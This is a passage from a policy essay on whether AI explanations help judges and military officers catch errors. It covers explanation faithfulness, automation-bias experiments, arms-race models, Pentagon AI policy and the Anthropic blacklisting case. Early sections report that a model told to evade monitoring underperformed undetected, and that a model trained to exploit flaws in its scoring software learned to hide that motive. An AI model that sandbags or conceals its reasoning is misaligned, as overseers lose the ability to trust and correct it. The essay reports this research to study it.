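If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the explanation removed 8 of every 30 mistakes, or about 27%. The measured reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations that a different model wrote for the same answer helped less, even when that model was more capable. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that other models lack.

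That is encouraging for a lawyer who wants to know which facts to dispute. But most of the mistakes remained, and 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. The predictors were AI systems, and a judge might learn more or less from the same explanation.

Newer models have weakened the argument from necessity, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of tasks without a chain of thought. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of them, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning.

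OpenAI's own tests support this. The GPT-6 Astra model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected. An innocent-looking chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence than it was a year ago. These results don't show that Astra routinely deceives people, though, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall.

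Training affects whether a model's stated reasons show how it decided. If developers reward only the final answer, a model can learn a shortcut and never mention it. Young notes that models in the Anthropic study that learned to exploit planted cues through such training disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Penalising disclosure can be worse. In an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to exploit known flaws in the software that scored its responses, and penalised it for mentioning them. The model learned not to disclose its motive when asked, but an internal feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 conversations the researchers checked.

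A developer who wants to sell a model to courts might train it not to write embarrassing reasoning, such as a remark about a defendant's neighbourhood. The remark would disappear, but the neighbourhood might still affect the recommendation. Buyers should therefore ask whether training rewarded or penalised anything in the chain of thought. If the developer trained the model to leave out such remarks, buyers can learn little from their absence about how the model decided.

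### Checking the argument on its merits

A judge may not need to know how the model reached its conclusion if she can check the argument herself. Mathematicians accept a valid proof even if its author first guessed the result. If a model writes that Reyes should stay in jail because he missed a hearing, and a clerk finds that he was in another county's jail that morning, the argument fails whether or not the missed hearing influenced the model.

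Checking a model's stated reasons works well when the evidence is available and settles the question. Suppose a model proposes a building as a target and cites two drone images from this morning that show soldiers unloading rockets. If Colonel Holt's staff confirm the images, find no sign of civilians and apply the legal rules themselves, she may have good grounds to attack. Those grounds wouldn't change if the model had really flagged the building because of an old database entry, but the model might later flag a school for the same reason and write a plausible justification.

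Checking an argument on its merits can also miss facts that the argument leaves out. Every statement about the taxi office, including those about the antenna and the cars at night, could be true and the conclusion could still be wrong. Holt's staff have to search for evidence against the conclusion, which takes longer than verifying the facts they were given.

Checking arguments one at a time fails more seriously when good arguments exist on both sides. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Avoiding active measures is a respectable principle, so a reader who saw only the first answer would have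 had no reason to object. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. This may not be typical, since the researchers found that the features linked to misleading explanations were mostly not sex, race or age.

Bail decisions leave similar room for bias. Imagine that a model handles 200 borderline cases, 100 from each of two neighbourhoods, and that the defendants are otherwise alike. It recommends detention for 60 people from one neighbourhood and 40 from the other. Each recommendation comes with accurate facts and a reasonable argument, so it passes review. About 20 people are in jail because of where they live, but no lawyer can prove this from one client's file.

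The pattern appears only when someone compares cases. If the neighbourhood made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.5% of the time. With only ten cases from each neighbourhood, a split of six to four would arise by chance about half the time, so a single judge might never see enough cases to notice the pattern. Rerunning the same files with only the address changed would give a clearer answer from fewer cases, provided nothing else in the files reveals the neighbourhood.

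Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, hopes to train an AI system that could answer such questions about another model, including whether that model treats people differently once it infers something about their identity. Until such a system exists and people have good reason to trust it, a court would have to arrange the comparisons itself. That requires access to the model and to many defendants' files, which a court administrator could get much more easily than Reyes's lawyer could.

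## Do explanations help people catch a system's mistakes?

A faithful explanation can prevent a wrongful detention or a mistaken strike only if the reader notices the error and rejects the recommendation. Researchers have tested how often this happens, with mostly discouraging results. In some of the best-known experiments, explanations didn't help people catch errors, or even made them more likely to accept bad advice.

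### The Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on a false alarm, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

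The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, they had about a minute to decide.

The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for this type of missile were very broad. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

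In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by a practice of defaulting to automatic settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone.

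An explanation of the computer's reasoning would probably not have saved the Tornado. A faithful one would have described the jet's speed and course, which were what the crew expected of an incoming missile. A warning that friendly jets returning to base could meet the same criteria might have helped, and so might another unit's radar picture.

People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's output when it is right. For example, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, and the crew overrode it. Making reviewers more suspicious of everything therefore doesn't solve the problem.

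### Who follows wrong advice?

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually got advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Moderate knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice. People with a moderate background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those who knew the least and 16% for those who knew the most. These figures include both good and bad changes, so they measure reliance on AI, not errors.

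Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original study. On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, while the public did so in 9.0%. About half of the trials involved wrong advice, so when the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer roughly 8% of the time and the public 18%.

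This is encouraging for armies. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, but the researchers still found a gap after adjusting for this. They don't know whether military training caused it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. Only half of the trials offered correct advice, so the figure would mean that people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. It therefore seems to include trials in which people's first answer was already correct.

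Neither study gave participants an explanation of the advice. They show how much explanations could help, which depends on the system as well as the reviewer. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of a better system's errors.

### Seeing how a model works

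*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a simple formula. Everyone who got this help saw essentially the same predictions, but some could also see the formula and others could not. The shorter version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

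People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But the formula badly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, and in three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't, which is a negative detection gain in the net-value model.

The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's odd layout. The difference disappeared in the experiment where people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. It also disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

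Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had themselves used the visible formula to design the test. They could see that it added a large sum per bathroom, so they knew what kind of flat it would misprice. A readable model can therefore help someone who sets out to find its flaws, even if it doesn't help someone working through one case after another. An expert who studies a court's points table for a week may find a problem that a judge with ten minutes per defendant would miss. The study's participants also got a fixed payment however well they did, so they had less reason to concentrate than a judge does.

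### Explanations as persuasion

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would have raised their scores. In one study, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time, so people would have done better by copying it every time.

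Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those with AI help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review or a short argument for the answer.

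On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, so they caught some of its errors. With an explanation added, accuracy was 88%, a difference small enough to be chance.

This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out only because the researchers counted both kinds of mistake equally. In a strike on a building, accepting a wrong recommendation may be far worse than rejecting a right one, and then the same explanations would do serious harm.

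Even explanations written by a human expert produced no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. Highlighting evidence for both possible answers seemed to make people a little more careful when the AI was wrong, but less accurate when it was right.

The book reviews were an exception, where people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did about 5 percentage points better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious, so participants learned to distrust it. Even this gain is far below the 30 points assumed in the earlier examples.

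### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues think people ignore explanations when checking them takes about as much work as doing the task alone (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

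On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit suggested by the system. On the largest mazes, which are slow to solve by hand, it led people to accept fewer wrong exits. In later studies, explanations reduced these errors more when they were easier to check. A highlighted route, for example, is easier to check than a written list of turns. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer paid more.

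These results suggest a rough rule. If q is the chance that the system is wrong, G is what catching an error is worth to the reviewer, and k is the effort of a check that would reveal any error, she has reason to check when:

q·G > k

Suppose catching an error is worth an hour of a reviewer's time. If she thinks the system is wrong in 10% of cases, a check is worth up to six minutes. If she thinks it is wrong in 1%, the limit is 36 seconds. This may be why very accurate systems produce more automation bias. The limit also depends on how much an error harms the reviewer, which can be much less than it harms the person who goes to jail.

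The maze explanations were unusually helpful, though. A valid route proves that the exit is right, whatever caused the AI to suggest it, so it works as a justification as well as an explanation. The researchers also made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A chart of feature attributions for Daniel Reyes's risk score gives the judge no comparable way to spot an error. An explanation such as "Missed hearing, 4 March, from the neighbouring county's database" is closer to a maze route, because a clerk can check it by phoning the county.

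### What DARPA's programme found

DARPA launched its explainable AI programme in 2016. It wanted models that were easier to explain but still accurate, and better ways to present explanations to users, according to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019). *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) quotes the programme's goal, which was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

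*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one team's main user study. People played a version of the computer game StarCraft II alone, with an AI helper, and with the helper after seeing explanations of its behaviour. The helper was good in some situations and bad in others, and players could choose when to use it. The study tested whether explanations teach people when to rely on a system, which Wood wants soldiers to learn through practice.

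In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning, who had managed the programme, and his colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was difficult enough, and could worsen it when they took too much effort to interpret. Both findings fit the maze results. Some teams found that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues saw with beer reviews. The effect probably depends on whether the explanation makes the error visible.

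### Combining the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

People with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. It mattered much more whether people were better at the task than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

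| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who could identify birds seem to have known when to overrule the AI, but people who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews mostly made the AI's answers worse. According to the Pentagon's older figures, human analysts recognised objects much better than Project Maven's software, so they should be able to correct many of its errors if they have time. People seem less likely to catch COMPAS's mistakes, because they predict reoffending about as badly as it does.

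Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. Overall, people with AI help again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

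This is some evidence that explanations from newer models are more useful, but it doesn't show much about detection gain. The experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. People can also do better than they would alone just by accepting more advice from a strong model, which is the problem Bansal and colleagues found in older research. A language model that writes persuasive explanations could raise average scores while making its remaining errors harder to catch.

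### Judges and risk scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed mostly American research and found that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They found little sign of judges following the scores blindly, which critics often fear.

The best evidence comes from the first randomised trial in a real court, which tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those in cases without it. The 70% doesn't show how much the tool influenced judges, since they would often agree with it anyway.

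The Public Safety Assessment is about as readable as a risk tool can be, so this result suggests that a readable tool isn't enough to improve decisions. But the trial compared decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it, so it can't show whether judges would have made more mistakes with the same scores and no list of factors.

Judges who override a tool don't always improve on it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which those who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little. In Virginia, judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give black defendants longer sentences. An explanation that encourages judges to trust their own views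 will therefore help some defendants and hurt others.

The Virginia tool's influence also declined over time, whereas we would expect it to grow if judges were gradually handing over their decisions. A judge can easily ignore a score from 1 to 6, but a draft judgment written by a language model may be harder to ignore because it gives her both a conclusion and the reasons for it.

### Trusting a ruling that may be wrong

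Explanations also affect the people subject to a decision. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes a study by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine an unfavourable court ruling made with AI assistance. Some read how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

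On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 for people told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 for people told how it had reached its recommendation. This seems to be mainly because people felt the court was treating them with respect.

When an explanation persuades someone not to appeal a correct ruling, they feel less aggrieved and the court avoids a pointless appeal. But if the ruling is wrong, an appeal may be the last chance to correct it. To take invented numbers, suppose 100 of 1,000 unfavourable rulings are wrong, half of the losers appeal, and every justified appeal succeeds. If explanations cut the appeal rate to 40%, for right and wrong rulings alike, they would prevent 90 hopeless appeals, but 10 more people would be stuck with a wrong ruling. That might be acceptable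 for parking fines, but it's a bad trade if those ten people are in prison.

A useful explanation would make people more likely to appeal wrong rulings and less likely to appeal correct ones. If the court tells Reyes that it relied on a missed hearing, he should want to appeal, because he knows the record is wrong. A description of how developers trained the software may reassure him without giving him anything to dispute. The reported results don't separate correct rulings from wrong ones. Researchers could test this by putting a factual mistake in some rulings and checking whether participants who receive those rulings are more likely to appeal when given an explanation.

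Courts should be careful about using higher trust as an argument for explanations. A plausible but unfaithful explanation might raise trust just as much.

### Conditions for a useful explanation

Explanations are most likely to help when a reviewer can check them much faster than she could do the whole task herself. Colonel Holt, who is deciding whether to strike a suspected command post, can't do much with a heat map that highlights the roof. A note that the system relied on an antenna in a nine-day-old image and that no second source supports it would help her more, because she could order a new image or ask someone who knows the town what the antenna is for.

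The note also helps by pointing her to evidence outside the model. An explanation of how the model works can show that it relied on the antenna, but she needs other information to learn that the antenna belongs to a taxi firm. The Tornado might have survived if the Patriot crew could have seen what other units knew about the airspace.

Neither feature helps a reviewer who has no time to use it, as in the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza or the first day of strikes on Iran. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

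An officer also needs the authority to refuse. If she has to defend every rejection to her superiors but never an approval, she has a reason to approve even when an explanation makes her doubtful. Kahn and colleagues note that, for soldiers, following standard procedures may mean trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the error comes from the organisation, and better explanations or better-trained officers won't do much to prevent it.

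Designers can push people to think before they accept an answer, for instance by making them wait for the AI's advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which these measures made people accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A court or an army that chooses between explanations by asking users which they prefer could easily end up with ones that help users catch fewer errors.

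## Why does competition weaken demands for explanation?

Checking where the data on a target came from takes time, and an army facing a fast enemy may feel it has none to spare. Courts with long queues and companies competing for contracts are under similar pressure. So even those who would like everybody to require explanations may have a reason to drop the requirement before others do.

### A game with two armies

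Suppose two rival armies each decide whether to require explanations from their targeting systems. The table shows invented payoffs, with army A's first.

| | B requires explanations | B skips them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A requires explanations | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A skips them | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B requires explanations, A gets 3 by skipping them and 2 by requiring them. If B skips them, A gets 1 by skipping them and 0 by requiring them. A does better by skipping either way, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both skip explanations and get 1 each, although both would get 2 by requiring them.

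Now suppose that skipping explanations also lowers an army's payoff by 2, because its system fails in ways nobody understands and hits its own troops. An army then gets 1 if it alone skips them and −1 if both armies do. Requiring explanations is therefore better whatever the other army does, and this holds for any reduction greater than 1.

But armies bear only part of the harm their errors do. If H is the total harm from skipping explanations and r is the share that falls on the army itself, it has a selfish reason to require explanations only when:

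r·H > 1

When a Patriot battery shoots down a friendly jet, r is close to 1. When a missile hits a school in another country, r might be 0.05. Even if H is 10, the army bears a harm of only 0.5. Both armies skip explanations, and each imposes a harm of 9.5 on outsiders.

This complicates the earlier argument that more harmful errors strengthen the case for explanations. In one earlier example, explanations were worth 1.471 per recommendation when acting on a wrong recommendation caused a harm of 100. An army that bears only 1% of that harm will act as if the harm were 1, and at that level explanations aren't worth having. Defendants are outsiders too, since a wrong risk score can put them in jail, not the company that sold it.

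### A model of the race to build AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, so when µ is low, cutting corners matters more than skill. Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

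Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win. But disaster also becomes more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is 1/n of them with n teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

s = µ / (e·n)

If the calculated safety level is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

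A race can become more dangerous when each team knows its own capability. In the case with two teams and maximum enmity, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to cut corners.

Requiring explanations is one kind of precaution, and judging by the model, the pressure to drop it depends on how much it slows work down. Competitors should be less likely to drop a provenance record that software prints automatically than a review that takes a week.

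However, in this model a disaster wipes out the winner's gains, so even a bitter rival has some reason to be careful. If disasters hurt only outsiders, a team could improve its chance of winning by cutting safety without harming itself, and every team would choose a safety level of 0. Mistaken strikes on foreign civilians are closer to this case than to the one Armstrong and colleagues modeled.

### The Pentagon's January memorandum

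The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He tells staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", which roughly means AI that doesn't quite do what people intend, but he doesn't estimate either risk.

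Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on contracting, hiring and data sharing. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In a speech described in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

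The memorandum doesn't abolish explanations or even mention explainability, and it uses the word "interpretable" only once, about the results of a project on deterrence. Colonel Holt, the officer with the suspected command post, would still have to obey the law of war, but an internal policy that required developers to document how a system works could be waived. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary, argues that the memorandum turns governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". That seems right, because an official who wanted to know why a system makes certain mistakes could once point to a rule, and now may have to persuade a board whose job is to remove barriers. Congress could put such rules into statute, where the board can't waive them. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports an early step in that direction.

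The memorandum also makes projects inside the Pentagon compete with one another. The Pentagon's AI office will rank them by speed and impact, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions. A manager who spends two months finding out why her software confuses taxi offices with command posts will look slow, and her work will count as impact only if someone tracks mistaken strikes.

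Thirty days can be long enough to test a model, given enough staff. In the earlier example of a flaw that appears once in 10,000 cases, a test needs about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding it. At ten minutes per case, that takes 5,000 hours, or about 31 people working for a month. But *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May the Pentagon went from one to eight approved suppliers of advanced models for its most secret networks, without a matching increase in evaluation staff. If all eight released a model in the same month, testing them all this way would take about 250 people.

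In 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half, on top of the cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team. Both groups existed partly to help commanders see errors. With fewer people doing this work, the army notices less of the harm it does, which has the same effect as a lower r.

### NSPM-11 and earlier texts

President Trump extended this policy to all national security agencies on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable":

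- Reliable systems perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robust systems keep performing when conditions change, including outside those they were meant for.
- Steerable systems let people shape their internal behaviour towards a set of objectives.
- Controllable systems let people monitor what happens and correct it.

A system can meet all four requirements without anybody knowing why it gave a particular output. The system that flagged the taxi office might do well in tests, cope with unfamiliar towns, pursue its developers' aims, and have an off switch, but Holt would still see only a score of 92%.

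Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz read it more favourably. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the automation bias experiments described earlier, sees more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than change, but doubts people will trust this White House to carry it out.

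The text partly supports them. It orders agencies to develop standard testing methods within 120 days and the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90. It also calls for a test range, if Congress provides the money. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the text doesn't specify which office is responsible for ensuring that systems are reliable and controllable, or direct any funding to that work.

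The memorandum also holds commanders accountable for how they use AI. A Pentagon official likewise said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This could counteract the race, because officers who expect to lose their careers over a mistaken strike have a strong reason to ask where a target came from, whatever the policy on explanations. But accountability only raises r if someone investigates and acts on the findings, and the Pentagon has been slow to release its report on Minab.

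Some earlier texts gave explanation a clearer place. NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, one of which was "explainability and traceability". Security Affairs' *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence* quotes the principle, which says that AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The word "appropriately" leaves NATO's members a lot of room to decide how understandable an application must be. The alliance's 2024 revision keeps all six principles, explainability included, while calling it vital to use new technologies such as generative AI "as soon as possible".

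The American texts were less demanding from the start. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles required AI to be "traceable", meaning that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. A 2023 rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons applied ethical principles to new weapons programmes, though Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched that year, has a similar clause on auditing and another on training users to understand a system's limits.

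These texts mainly concern how developers built a system, so even full compliance might not have told Holt why the software flagged one building. The requirement that has faded is therefore fairly modest, but losing it would hinder investigators. Auditing a targeting system's data sources is one of the few ways to discover, before a strike, that nobody has updated them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

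Competition between suppliers can weaken safeguards too. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out certain uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It believed Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be.

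At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. Three days later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label that keeps it out of sensitive military contracts. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

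In the two-player game, an army gets 0 if it is the only one to require explanations, and Anthropic's position was similar. The comparison isn't perfect, because the government used its legal powers against the company and didn't just buy from someone else. But the government's threat to leave would have been much weaker if every supplier had insisted on the same limits.

The dispute was about how the Pentagon may use Claude, not whether Claude has to explain itself. Opacity came up in the lawsuits mainly as a reason to distrust the supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case for the designation, warned of having to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The government later conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. In August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's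 criticism of the government.

A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

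On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

Judge Rao's description is accurate, but it applies equally to the models replacing Claude. If opacity makes a model too unpredictable for combat, the Pentagon has reason to demand better evidence from every supplier. It already has some ways to get this evidence. According to the California order, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model with realistic requests before approving it. The order also treats it as undisputed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. A model might still refuse a task because of its training,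 but such tests could reveal many of these refusals in advance.

### Do rivals skip explanations?

NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It offers no evidence for this, and Chinese military writing is more mixed. For his 2024 report *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that Chinese defence experts had many doubts about military AI, including whether commanders could trust it.

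These articles show that Chinese experts know about the problem, but not that the Chinese military delays weapons because of it. Little is publicly known about how the military tests its systems. However, an army under tight political control has its own reasons to dislike software that behaves unpredictably.

In the game above, skipping explanations is the best choice whatever China does. That changes if an army that skips alone gets 1.5 instead of 3. Each army then does best by copying the other. It gets 2 by requiring explanations if its rival does, and 1 by skipping them if its rival does. A false belief that the rival has stopped requiring explanations could then lead both sides to stop.

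Information about rivals would help here, although it increased the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The teams in that model learned about capabilities, whereas these armies would learn about precautions. An army can therefore gain from telling its rival how it tests its systems, even if it keeps secret how well they perform.

### The case for speed

Slow approval can cost lives too. Suppose a system that warns soldiers of incoming drones would save four lives a month, and that a six-month review has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill 100 people. The review costs 24 lives and saves 20 on average, so the army would do better without it. A one-month review with a 15% chance of finding the flaw costs four lives and saves 15, which makes it better than either. (These numbers are invented.)

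This is a good argument for faster reviews, and even critics of the current policy accept part of it. Kane and Chaudhry think the barriers the Pentagon removed should have gone long ago. Much of the old delay came from contracting and hiring, which do nothing to help a commander understand why a system flagged a building. Hegseth could have sped up both without treating testing as a barrier.

The argument is also stronger for some systems than for others. Soldiers die if a drone warning system arrives late, but if Holt's software arrives a month late, her staff go on finding command posts the old way, which is slower but may not be much worse.

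Kane and Chaudhry challenge the case for speed by arguing that haste can slow adoption. They say that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and work around it. They also think that military advantage depends more on how widely an army can use a technology than on who fields it first. The Pentagon's failure to meet its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects gives them some support.

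But operators abandon a tool only when they notice its failures. A soldier soon finds out when a drone has lost its way, but an officer who approves targets often doesn't learn that the software was wrong, and she may keep trusting it for years. Users' distrust therefore protects the army's own people much better than it protects foreign civilians.

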